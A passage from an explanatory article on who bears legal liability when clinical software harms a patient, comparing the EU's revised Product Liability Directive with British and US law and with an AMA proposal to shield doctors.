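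The AMA's shield on its own could leave patients worse off. A patient who can now sue an insured doctor would instead have to sue a software company, which is harder. Shielding the doctor is fair to the patient only if her new claim is at least as usable as the one it replaces.

The European Union's revised *Product Liability Directive* (2024) creates a claim of this kind for products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, software is a product whether it comes inside a machine or runs on the maker's servers, and the maker is liable for a defect even if the maker was not careless.

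Suppose the software that failed to load the blood test was on sale in a country that has adopted these rules. They would help the patient in several ways:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs of the data the software loaded. The court must protect trade secrets, but they are not a reason to disclose nothing.
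- If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the software was defective. It does the same if she shows that the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned.
- If the case is so complex that proof would still be excessively difficult, she only has to show that the software was probably defective, or that a defect probably caused her injury. The court then presumes the rest, unless the maker can rebut it.
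- The maker cannot reduce what it owes her by arguing that the doctor should have caught the mistake, or by relying on a contract that excludes its liability.

The last of these matters most to doctors. HeartWise could point to a licence that left medical decisions to the clinic, but under the directive the maker of defective software would still owe the patient full compensation, even if a careless doctor had contributed to the harm. The patient could still sue the doctor for negligence under national law. But the maker would no longer be so much harder to sue than the doctor, and Lawton and colleagues gave that difficulty as the main reason doctors become liability sinks.

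The directive also has gaps. Like Britain's Consumer Protection Act, it generally excuses a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, although countries may remove this defence for some products. The defence should not cover an inaccuracy that the maker could have found by comparing results across ethnic groups, even if no doctor could have found it. It could cover a kind of error that nobody yet knew how to test for, leaving the patient uncompensated unless another claim succeeded. Hospitals will also keep using software that reached the market before the deadline, and the older rules apply to it unless the maker modifies it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

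British patients will not get these advantages unless the Law Commission's review leads to a similar reform. Even if a court accepted that the software was a product, the patient could not rely on presumptions like the directive's, because the Consumer Protection Act has none. For now, if an English court cleared the doctor, the patient would usually have to prove that the maker or the hospital was negligent.

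In the United States, whether a patient can hold the software's maker liable varies by state, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Federal approval can also block a patient's claim, because it protects some devices from claims under state law. Mello points out that a company cannot use this protection if it insists its software is not a medical device, and the article suggests that this could lead some makers to seek approval. Approval might make the software safer but weaken a patient's claim. If a state adopted the AMA's shield without making the maker clearly liable, a patient would lose her claim against an insured doctor and might have no workable claim to replace it.
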